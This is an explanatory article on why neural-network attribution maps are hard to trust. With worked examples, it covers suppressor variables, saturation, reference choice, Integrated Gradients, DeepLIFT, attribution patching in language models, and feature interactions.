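# Why attribution maps are hard to trust: interactions between features, noise from the method and noise from the network

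## What an attribution map shows and why its noise is hard to explain

An attribution map gives each input feature of a neural network a score that should show how much that feature contributed to one prediction. In an image the features are pixels, and the map usually appears as a heat map over the picture. In text they are words or parts of words, and in a DNA sequence they are the letters A, C, G and T. Engineers use these maps to check whether a network relies on sensible features, and biologists use them to look for new patterns. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a radiologist checking a network's cancer diagnosis. The radiologist would probably trust the diagnosis if the map marked tissue that also looked suspicious to them, and might reject the network if the map marked something else.

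Both reactions assume that the map is right, but many maps look too messy to justify that assumption. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives a typical example. The image network VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a dog with a book as "greyhound", with a probability of 35%. Two attribution methods marked the dog but also some areas around the book, and another, Grad-CAM, marked only the book. The network may have responded to the book, or the methods may have put the scores in the wrong place. Molnar sees no way to tell which, because nobody has the correct map for comparison.

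### How a network's output becomes a map

A trained network is a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d), a list of d numbers, and returns a number f(x). For a classifier, this number is normally the logit of one class, the raw score before the network turns its scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))), so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 2 means about 88%. Attribution maps usually explain the logit rather than the probability, because with many classes the probability of "dog" also rises when the logit for "cat" falls.

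An attribution method takes a model f and an input x and returns a score φᵢ for every feature xᵢ. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method relies on assumptions, because using it requires choosing what to compare the input with or how far from x to look.

The gradient consists of the derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, which describe only how the output responds to small changes in the input. If the derivative for a pixel is 3, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. A map of these derivatives is called a saliency map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates it with the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, where the size of a weight shows the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are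 the derivatives. The gradient alone measures sensitivity. Many methods multiply each derivative by the value of its feature, and the result, gradient × input, roughly measures what the feature contributed to the output.

Occlusion makes larger changes. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early version in which Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image with a grey patch and recorded the probability of the correct class for each position of the patch. The grey serves as neutral content. An input that is entirely neutral, such as a black image or an all-zero sequence, is called a reference input, x′. Some methods, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, build the whole map by comparing the input x with x′. Their scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

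A network cannot multiply letters, so DNA must first be turned into numbers. In one-hot coding, each position becomes a column of four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the rest. The sequence GATTGCATGCCA becomes a 4 × 12 grid with twelve 1s. Suppose a network has to predict whether a certain protein will attach to this sequence. Such proteins recognise short patterns, or motifs. RBFOX1, for instance, binds RNA at UGCAUG, which is written TGCATG in DNA because DNA has T where RNA has U. This motif fills positions 4 to 9 of the example. If the motif is all that matters, a good map has high scores on those six letters and scores near zero on the other six.

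In silico mutagenesis produces the map by changing one letter at a time to each of the three alternatives, running the network on every altered sequence and recording how the prediction changes. If the original sequence has a logit of 3.0, and the sequence with an A in place of the C at position 6 has a logit of 0.5, that substitution scores −2.5. For a sequence of length L, the results fill a 4 × L grid, as Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Learning and Explainable AI*. The review *Transformer models in genomics* rates such perturbation methods as closest to what experimental biologists mean by the effect of a mutation, but computationally demanding at the scale of a genome. Twelve letters take 36 extra predictions. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* applied the technique to the DNA model AlphaGenome over a 170-letter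 window, which takes 510. By contrast, one backward pass through a network yields the gradient for all positions at once.

### What the network uses and what matters in the data

People use attribution maps to learn both what a particular network uses to reach its output and what in the data carries information about the target, often without noticing that these are different questions. The answers can differ even when the model is perfect and the map is exact, as a model with only two inputs can show.

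*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels of a brain recording. The first picks up the signal of interest, s, together with a strong disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat, so x₁ = s + d. The second picks up only the disturbance, so x₂ = d. The best model subtracts the second channel from the first, so f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = s. If s = 2 and d = 5, then x₁ = 7, x₂ = 5 and the output is 2. The gradient is (1, −1), so gradient × input gives 7 for the first channel and −5 for the second.

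This map is faithful because its scores add up to the output, and setting x₂ to zero moves the output from 2 to 7. But x₂ contains none of the signal, so a surgeon who used the map to locate the brain activity would look in the wrong place. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target, but it improves the prediction because the model can use it to cancel a disturbance in another feature.

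Other values of s and d, with the same model, show how such scores behave from one input to the next:

| s | d | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| −2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 3 | −5 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | −3 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The score of x₂ is always −d, so it is the same for s = 2 and s = −2 and changes sign with the heartbeat. Over many recordings it would look like noise, although every value is exact. In the first row of the table, the signal contributes (2, 0) to the map and the disturbance contributes (5, −5). The two disturbance terms cancel when the model adds everything up, but they remain in the map because it shows each feature separately. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, trace the noisy look of some image maps to this effect. They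 also tested whether real networks work this way. For the neurons of VGG-16, a direction learned from the data captured more of the information in the input than the neuron's own weights did, which suggests that much of what those weights do is cancel disturbances.

A suppressor can get a larger weight than an informative feature. In a second example from the 2013 paper on brain recordings, the first channel alone correlates with the class label at 0.83 and the second at 0.04. The best linear combination reaches 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Ordinary data contain suppressors too. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues mention a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects for age, and age then shows up in the map.

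Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) argue in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that methods are at fault when they give importance to a suppressor. They propose that a feature can count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. In their two-feature model, the best weights stand in the ratio w₂/w₁ = −c·σ₁/σ₂, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features and σ₁ and σ₂ are its standard deviations. The suppressor, x₂, therefore gets a weight of zero only if the noise is uncorrelated, and most of the popular methods they analysed give it a non-zero score otherwise. This is a serious failing if the map is meant to show which features are associated with the target in the data. If it is meant to show what the network uses, the criterion seems wrong, since a score of zero for x₂ would suggest that the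 model could do without it. The criterion can also rule out two features that matter only in combination, because each can be independent of the target.

The word "uses" is also ambiguous. If the heartbeat gets stronger, both channels rise together and the output doesn't change. The output responds to x₂ only when x₂ changes alone, which never happens in this recording. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues conclude from a similar case that the notion of a model "using a feature" is questionable. A faithful map can still be read more modestly, as a description of what the function does when someone edits its input, whether or not the edited input would ever occur naturally.

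Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that either question can be the right one. They worked with Shapley values, which are computed by revealing the features one by one in every possible order and averaging the change in the expected output that each feature brings. The result depends on how the method fills in the hidden features. An "interventional" version ignores their correlation with the known features, and an "observational" version respects it. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The interventional map gave body mass index a score of zero. The observational map gave it a nonzero score because it correlates with features the model uses.

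The better version depended on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, Chen and colleagues set each applicant's highest-scoring features to their average values, and the predicted risk fell much further when they used the interventional ranking. When 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, the observational ranking found more of those 40.

### Noise from the method and noise from the network

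Suppose a gradient-based map of GATTGCATGCCA has a high score on the C at position 11, outside the motif. This score can mislead a reader in three ways. One is that the C may matter only when some other letter is present. A map with one score per letter cannot show such an interaction.

The score may instead be method noise, which comes from how the method computes the map rather than from how the network responds to possible inputs. For example, the gradient might be steep at this input even though changing position 11 to A, G or T never changes the logit, whatever the other letters are.

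Or it may be representation noise, where the score correctly reflects the function the network learned, but that function differs from the pattern it should have learned. If many of the training sequences that bind the protein happened to have a C near the end, the network may have learned to use that C, and the map is faithful to the network.

Reducing method noise takes a better method, but reducing representation noise requires changing the network, because a better method would only show the same wrong letters more clearly. But the two kinds of noise can look identical on a map. Koo and Ploenzke (2019) describe this problem in genomics in a workshop paper, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Beyond Attribution Methods* (preprint posted February 2020). They write that it is difficult to tell whether scores are noisy because of "an artifact of the attribution method itself" or because the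 network has learned poor representations. Even networks with state-of-the-art predictions, they add, can yield unreliable scores.

Scores that look like noise may also reflect real biology. Koo and Ploenzke describe the case of ResidualBind, a network that predicts how proteins bind RNA. The protein VTS1 prefers the letters GCUGG in the loop of a hairpin, where the RNA strand folds back on itself. In silico mutagenesis gave high scores to this motif and to many other letters. The developers suspected that the other letters were related to the fold. They placed the motif in synthetic sequences with and without a hairpin and compared the average predictions, a method called global importance analysis. The motif had a clear effect in the hairpin loop, so the scattered scores probably reflected a real biological pattern.

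The question was still open in October 2025. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) use gradients to find the regions of training images that influenced a later prediction. They describe raw maps of this kind as often dominated by noise, and write that it "remains uncertain" whether the noise encodes real features of the network or results from the limits of the method. They smooth it by averaging over perturbed copies of each image. In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) called the reliability of attribution uncertain for networks that predict a person's height from more than half a million genetic variants, so they added artificial variants with known effects and counted how many the maps recovered.

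The great advantage of genetic data is that researchers can plant a known answer in this way, most completely in synthetic DNA with motifs at known positions. Planting a motif determines which letters matter in the data, but the network may still use other letters. A high score outside the motif could therefore be noise from either the attribution method or the network.

Some cases are hard to place under either definition. In the suppressor example, the model is perfect and the map is exact, so neither a better network nor a more faithful method would remove the score of −5. *Feature salience* (2026) tested five attribution methods on image classifiers and found that a watermark stood out in the maps from all five, even for a network trained on images without watermarks. That network cannot have learned to associate the watermark with a class, but it may still respond to the watermark's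 sharp edges. Alternatively, the methods may highlight sharp edges whatever the network does.

When DNA is one-hot encoded, a gradient also measures how the network would respond to a position with, say, 0.9 of a C and 0.3 of an A, which no real sequence contains. That response is a real property of the trained function, but it is irrelevant to any sequence the network will receive. It counts as method noise by the definition above, even though it comes from the network's weights.

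## How gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT scores are computed

The noise that a method adds to a map comes from how it calculates scores, and functions of two inputs are enough to show most of it. A gradient uses only the function's slope at the input. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input, and DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity at the two ends of that line.

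### Gradients and saturation

Most networks consist of layers of units. A unit computes a weighted sum, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where the constant b is its bias. It often passes the sum through a ReLU, which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule, the derivative of the final output with respect to any input is a sum over the routes from that input to the output, where each route contributes the product of the slopes along it. A ReLU has a slope of 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, so routes through an inactive unit add nothing to the gradient.

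In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe gradient × input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. For one-hot DNA, the score at each position is the gradient for the letter that is present, because the other three entries are 0. Multiplying by the input can make image maps look cleaner, but in *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) point out that it acts as a filter that does not depend on the model.

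The gradient and gradient × input both fail where the function is flat. An example is f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂), which could describe a protein that binds equally well to a sequence with one or two copies of its motif. At the input (1, 1) the sum is 2 and the output stays at its maximum of 1, a state called saturation. A slight change to either feature has no effect, so both derivatives are 0. Setting one feature to 0 still leaves a sum of 1, so occluding one feature at a time also gives each a score of 0. But setting both to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The zero scores are correct as measures of the effect of changing either feature alone, but a reader who takes them as contributions would conclude that neither feature matters.

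A bias can cause the opposite error. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows this with a single ReLU whose bias is −10. At x = 9.99, the output and the gradient × input score are both 0. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the score jumps to 10.01. The difference is the bias's contribution of −10, which the map doesn't show. In the paper's experiments on synthetic DNA, gradient × input rose suddenly once a stretch of sequence resembled a motif closely enough, and then hardly distinguished good matches from better ones. Weak matches could therefore get scores that were far too high.

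### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a requirement they call sensitivity. If the input and the reference differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Gradients break this rule under saturation. Integrated Gradients satisfies it by moving in a straight line from the reference x′ to the input x and averaging the gradient on the way:

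φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the saturation example with reference (0, 0), the points on the line are (α, α) and the sum x₁ + x₂ is 2α. The output rises until α reaches 0.5, and both derivatives are 1. After that, the output is flat and both derivatives are 0. Each derivative averages 0.5 along the line, and multiplying by xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 1 gives each feature a score of 0.5.

The scores add up to 1, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). In general, Integrated Gradients scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Let g(α) be the output at position α on the line from x′ to x. By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating each term from 0 to 1 gives that feature's score, so the scores add up to g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′).

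Completeness fixes the total score but not how it is divided among the features. A path that raises x₁ from 0 to 1 before raising x₂ would give x₁ the whole score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, and the total would still be correct. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features that have equal values and play the same role in the function.

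Software replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

φᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

With one step and an all-zero reference, Integrated Gradients is the same as gradient × input. With five steps in the saturation example, the derivatives are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so each feature scores 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 101 steps, each feature scores 0.495. Comparing the total with f(x) − f(x′) helps check whether there are enough steps, though errors in individual scores can cancel out in the total. Sundararajan and colleagues report needing 20 to 300 gradient computations. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found 128 steps sufficient for the image network AlexNet, compared with a 300-step result.

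Using more steps in Integrated Gradients does not always change the results much. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues got similar results with 5 and 10 steps, and both performed about as well as gradient × input. They concluded that saturation is uncommon in that data.

Completeness is also a reason to explain the logit rather than the probability. In an example from the 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, the logit is x₁ + x₂ and the reference is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. At (100, 0) the probability is almost 1, so x₁ gets 0.5. At (100, 100) the probability is still almost 1, so the two features share the same 0.5 and get 0.25 each. If the scores explain the logit, x₁ gets 100 in both cases.

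### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT gets by with a single backward pass. It runs the network on the reference and on the input, and records for every neuron t the difference Δt between its two activations. It then divides each difference among the neurons that feed into t, so that their contributions add up to Δt. A contribution divided by the feeding neuron's own difference is a multiplier:

m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx

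DeepLIFT combines multipliers as the chain rule combines derivatives, multiplying them along each path from an input to the output and then adding up the results. For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. For a nonlinear unit with one input, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. When the change in the input is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the gradient instead to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

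A network can compute min(1, x₁ + x₂) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). The saturation example then works out as follows:

| Quantity | At the reference (0, 0) | At the input (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = ReLU(z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| f = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier is −1 from each feature to z, −1/−2 = 0.5 from z to h, and −1 from h to f. The multiplier from z to h is nonzero even though the gradient of the ReLU at the input is 0. The product of the three multipliers is 0.5. Each feature changed by 1, so each scores 0.5, as with Integrated Gradients.

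The two methods do not always agree. Sarpong and Commey describe them as coinciding for small changes in the input when a network has only linear layers and simple monotone units, and as diverging once it has attention or skip connections. Large changes can separate them even in a plain ReLU network. Consider two ways of writing the same function:

- Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

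Networks A and B give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with reference (0, 0), both output 1. In network A, the outer sum rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while the output rises by 1. DeepLIFT's Rescale multiplier is therefore 0.5, and the scores for x₁ and x₂ are 1.5 and −0.5. In network B, the inner ReLU rises by 2 while x₁ rises by 3, so its multiplier is 2/3. The outer ReLU's multiplier is 1, and the scores are 2 and −1. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks because it uses only derivatives of the overall function.

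Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT lacks a property they call implementation invariance. It can produce different maps for two networks that give the same output for every input. The random starting weights alone could determine which of the two networks training produces, and the difference between their DeepLIFT maps would then be entirely method noise.

### When one input limits the output

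Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule share a weakness, which the function f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) illustrates. The reference is again (0, 0). At (3, 1) the output is 1, and setting either feature to 0 would reduce it to 0.

Integrated Gradients follows the line of points (3α, α). Along this line, x₂ is always the smaller value, so the derivatives are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The scores are 3 × 0 = 0 for x₁ and 1 × 1 = 1 for x₂.

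For DeepLIFT, suppose the network computes the minimum as x₁ − h, with h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 2, so the Rescale multiplier is 1. x₁ contributes 3 to the change in h, and x₂ contributes −1. The output subtracts h, so x₁ scores 3 − 3 = 0 and x₂ scores 0 − (−1) = 1.

Shrikumar and colleagues regard this as misleading because both inputs are relevant to a minimum. Their remedy, the RevealCancel rule, splits the input of each nonlinear unit g into its positive part Δz⁺ and its negative part Δz⁻. It measures the effect of each part twice, once on its own and once after adding the other part, and takes the average:

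- Δh⁺ = ½[g(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − g(z⁰)] + ½[g(z⁰ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − g(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]
- Δh⁻ = ½[g(z⁰ + Δz⁻) − g(z⁰)] + ½[g(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − g(z⁰ + Δz⁺)]

Here z⁰ = 0, Δz⁺ = 3 (from x₁) and Δz⁻ = −1 (from x₂). The positive part raises h by 3 when added first and by 2 when added after the negative part, so Δh⁺ is the average, 2.5. The negative part doesn't change h when added first, because the ReLU is already at 0, and lowers it by 1 when added after the positive part, so Δh⁻ = −0.5. The output is x₁ − h, so x₁ gets a score of 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and x₂ gets −(−0.5) = 0.5.

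| Method | min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | min(x₁, x₂) at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Gradient × input | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Occlusion of one feature | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 are not clearly better for the minimum. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". The scores 0 and 1 show which input limits the output, while equal scores show that the output needs both. RevealCancel also gives the same pair of scores to a function that needs both features and to one that needs only one of them, which is a limit of having one score per feature.

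Shrikumar and colleagues planted up to three copies each of the motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, in random 200-letter DNA sequences. One of the network's tasks was to detect sequences with both motifs. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule sometimes gave a TAL1 motif a total score of zero or less, even though the answer depended on it. Using DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule in the fully connected layer, which combines evidence from the whole sequence, corrected this.

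In the earlier, convolutional layers, however, RevealCancel made the maps noisier. Units in these layers often act as motif detectors that output 0 below a threshold. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, z − 5), its reference is z = 0, and it receives +8 from some letters and −6 from others. The sum is 2, so the unit outputs 0, and Rescale gives every letter a score of 0. RevealCancel also includes the case where the unit receives the +8 without the −6, so it gives the first group a total of 1.5 and the second −1.5. Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner maps by using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer.

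### The choice of reference

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT explain the difference between the network's output for an input and its output for a reference, so the map depends on the reference. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives scores of 0.5 and 0.5. With reference (1, 0), it gives 0 and 1, because only x₂ differs from the reference. In an image, a black reference gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the network recognises an object by its dark parts.

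Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested how saliency methods respond when every input is shifted by a constant. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They made a copy for images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0. If m is the shift added to the original input x, and a first-layer unit has weights w and bias b, its counterpart in the copy has the bias b − wᵀm. The counterpart computes wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b, the same value as the original unit. The two networks therefore have the same outputs, gradients and accuracy (98.3%).

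Their gradient × input maps still differ. If the derivative for a pixel is 3, a black pixel scores 0 in the original and −3 in the copy, while a white pixel scores 3 in the original and 0 in the copy, so the scores move from the digit to the background. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference also gave different maps for the two networks. It gave the same map for both when the reference was made of the darkest value in the data.

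Kindermans and colleagues call the missing property input invariance, meaning that a map should respond to a transformation of the input only as the model does. When they replaced the uniform shift with a checkered pattern, the pattern appeared in the maps, and Integrated Gradients failed with every reference they tried. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the input, succeeded or failed along with the method it was applied to.

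These results are less damaging to Integrated Gradients than to gradient × input, because the reference in Integrated Gradients can be shifted along with the data. The difference (x + m) − (x′ + m) is then still x − x′, and the gradients along the line are the same, so the map cannot change. The checkered pattern caused trouble because the references did not include it. Gradient × input cannot be corrected this way, since its reference is always zero. This matters in ordinary use because many image pipelines subtract the average colour before the network receives the image, so an all-zero reference means average colour, not black.

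DNA has no obvious neutral input to use as a reference, and an all-zero grid contains no letters. Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results with a reference that held the background frequency of each letter at every position (0.3 for A and T, 0.2 for C and G), and by averaging the scores over several shuffled versions of the sequence. Shuffling keeps the letters but usually destroys the motifs.

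Averaging over more shuffled references makes the map less noisy. Suppose position 6 of GATTGCATGCCA, which is a C, contributes 2 to the logit if it holds a C, −1 if it holds an A, and 0 if it holds a G or T. Its score is 3 if the shuffled reference has an A at that position, 2 if it has a G or T, and 0 if it also has a C. Each letter occurs three times in the sequence, so all four are equally likely at that position in the reference. The average score is 1.75, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The typical error of the average falls to 0.34 with 10 references and 0.11 with 100. With only one reference, an average of 1.5 of the six motif letters would score zero because the shuffle left the same letter in place.

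Scores averaged over several references keep a form of completeness, because they add up to f(x) minus the average output over those references (*Integrated Gradient Correlation*, 2024). In synthetic sequences with planted motifs, using more than about ten shuffled sequences as references improves motif recovery only marginally. More shuffles reduce the random error, but they don't show whether a shuffled sequence is the right comparison.

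### Attribution patching in language models

The same arithmetic can score the internal parts of a language model instead of its inputs. Suppose a researcher wants to know which parts of a model produce "Mary" when it completes "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to". Activation patching runs the model on this prompt but replaces one part's activation with its value from a second prompt, in which the names are swapped. The change in the output is that part's effect. This requires a new run for every part, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in the model Chinchilla 70B.

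Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If n is the activation of a part and L is the measure of the output, such as the difference between the logits of the two names, the estimate is:

effect of n ≈ (n(second prompt) − n(original prompt)) · ∂L/∂n

Attribution patching is gradient × input with the second prompt as the reference, apart from the sign. Kramár and colleagues recommend using it to choose candidates and then checking the highest-scoring ones with activation patching. This check removes false positives but misses parts that the estimate wrongly scores near zero.

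Saturated attention is one cause of such misses. An attention head scores the key at each position it can use against a query from the current position, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. When only one key changes, its weight is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is its score relative to the others. At s = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If patching lowers s to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a change of −0.498, but the gradient predicts a change of 0.0025 × (−6), or about −0.015. The gradient also underestimates large changes when the weight starts near 0. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight a becomes large only after its score has risen by about log(1/a), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001.

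Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax with the patched query or key. They then multiply the true change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights, so the linear approximation applies only to the computation after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

Misses also arise when effects cancel. Suppose a part raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimate is almost exactly zero. GradDrop addresses this by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. When the layer that carries the −0.90 is blocked, the estimate reflects the direct effect. In the language model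 Pythia-12B, two of the three worst misses that GradDrop corrected had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the backward pass more thoroughly. It replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older attribution method that passes the output back through the network using a separate rule for each type of layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that the forward pass stays the same. The backward pass treats the attention weights and the scaling factors of normalisation layers as constants, and it halves the gradient where a layer multiplies two activations, a·b. Otherwise each factor would receive the full product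 ab, and the total would be twice the output.

On 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary, relevance patching matched activation patching better than attribution patching did across eight models. The largest gains were in the residual stream, which carries information between layers, and in the outputs of the MLP layers, which process each position separately. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. But relevance patching holds the attention weights constant, so no score can flow back through them to the queries and keys, and the method leaves out the effects that saturated attention hides. These effects may often be small. When *Whose Effect Is It?* froze the attention weights, patching a model's whole internal state at a position kept 0.90 of its effect.

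Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the gradient and correct its error. If δ is the change in an activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure, the largest part of the error is normally ½δᵀHδ. One more backward pass computes this term. For large changes, the correction can proceed in K smaller steps, and the bound on the remaining error then shrinks in proportion to 1/K². The table gives the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task is the one described above, and the factual task tests recall of facts.

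| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run (about 25 GPU-days) |

The five-step correction needs as many backward passes as ten steps of Integrated Gradients and is about as accurate. In Pythia-410M the changes were too large for a single step, and using one more than doubled the error. On the factual task, every method had an error of about 40% or more.

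A correction that is large relative to the original estimate also warns that the estimate may be inaccurate. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated one attention head by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th. The correction for this head was 1.32 times the estimate, far above the warning threshold of 0.3, and applying it moved the head up to 12th. On Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were wrong by that much.

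Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises in the layers after the patched component, so fixes at the component itself are incomplete. Their main evidence is that the curvature of the whole network differed from that of a neuron's own activation function by factors of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated. The softmax fix for queries and keys is still useful. In the attention example above, a one-step second-order correction moves the estimate only from −0.015 to −0.059, when the true change is −0.498, because the curve's second derivative is also small.

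How well attribution patching works still depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with activation patching in π0.5, a robot-control model, and found no significant correlation between their results (r = 0.089). Attribution patching predicted that directional perturbations would have the largest positive effect of any perturbation type, but their measured effect was negative.

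## Why one score per feature hides interactions

Two features interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. A map with one score per feature cannot show this, however accurately a method computes the scores. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) compares two networks on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, and a simpler convolutional network rated it negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" together raised the output, although "bad" is a negative word. The convolutional network responded mostly to negative pairs, such as "movie" and "bad".

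### Two definitions of an interaction

Suppose that two features can each be present (1) or absent (0). Their interaction is the mixed difference:

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

The interaction between x₁ and x₂ is the effect of adding x₁ when x₂ is present, f(1, 1) − f(0, 1), minus its effect when x₂ is absent, f(1, 0) − f(0, 0). It is zero if x₁ has the same effect in both cases. Any other input features keep fixed values during the comparison, and the result can depend on those values.

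The other definition uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point. If Δᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the change in feature i from the reference input, then

f(x) ≈ f(x′) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ) Δᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ) Δᵢ Δⱼ

The first sum has a separate term for each feature. The interactions are the terms of the second sum in which i and j differ. For two features, they add up to (∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂) Δ₁Δ₂, which is close to the mixed difference when the changes are small. First-order methods drop the whole second sum, including these interactions.

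For f = x₁x₂, with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1), both first derivatives at the reference are 0. A first-order estimate therefore predicts no change, and the interaction term accounts for the whole output of 1. Gradient × input uses the derivatives at the input, which are both 1, so its scores add up to 2. The missing second-order term would subtract 1. A method that drops the interaction can therefore miss a joint effect or count it twice, depending on where it takes the derivatives.

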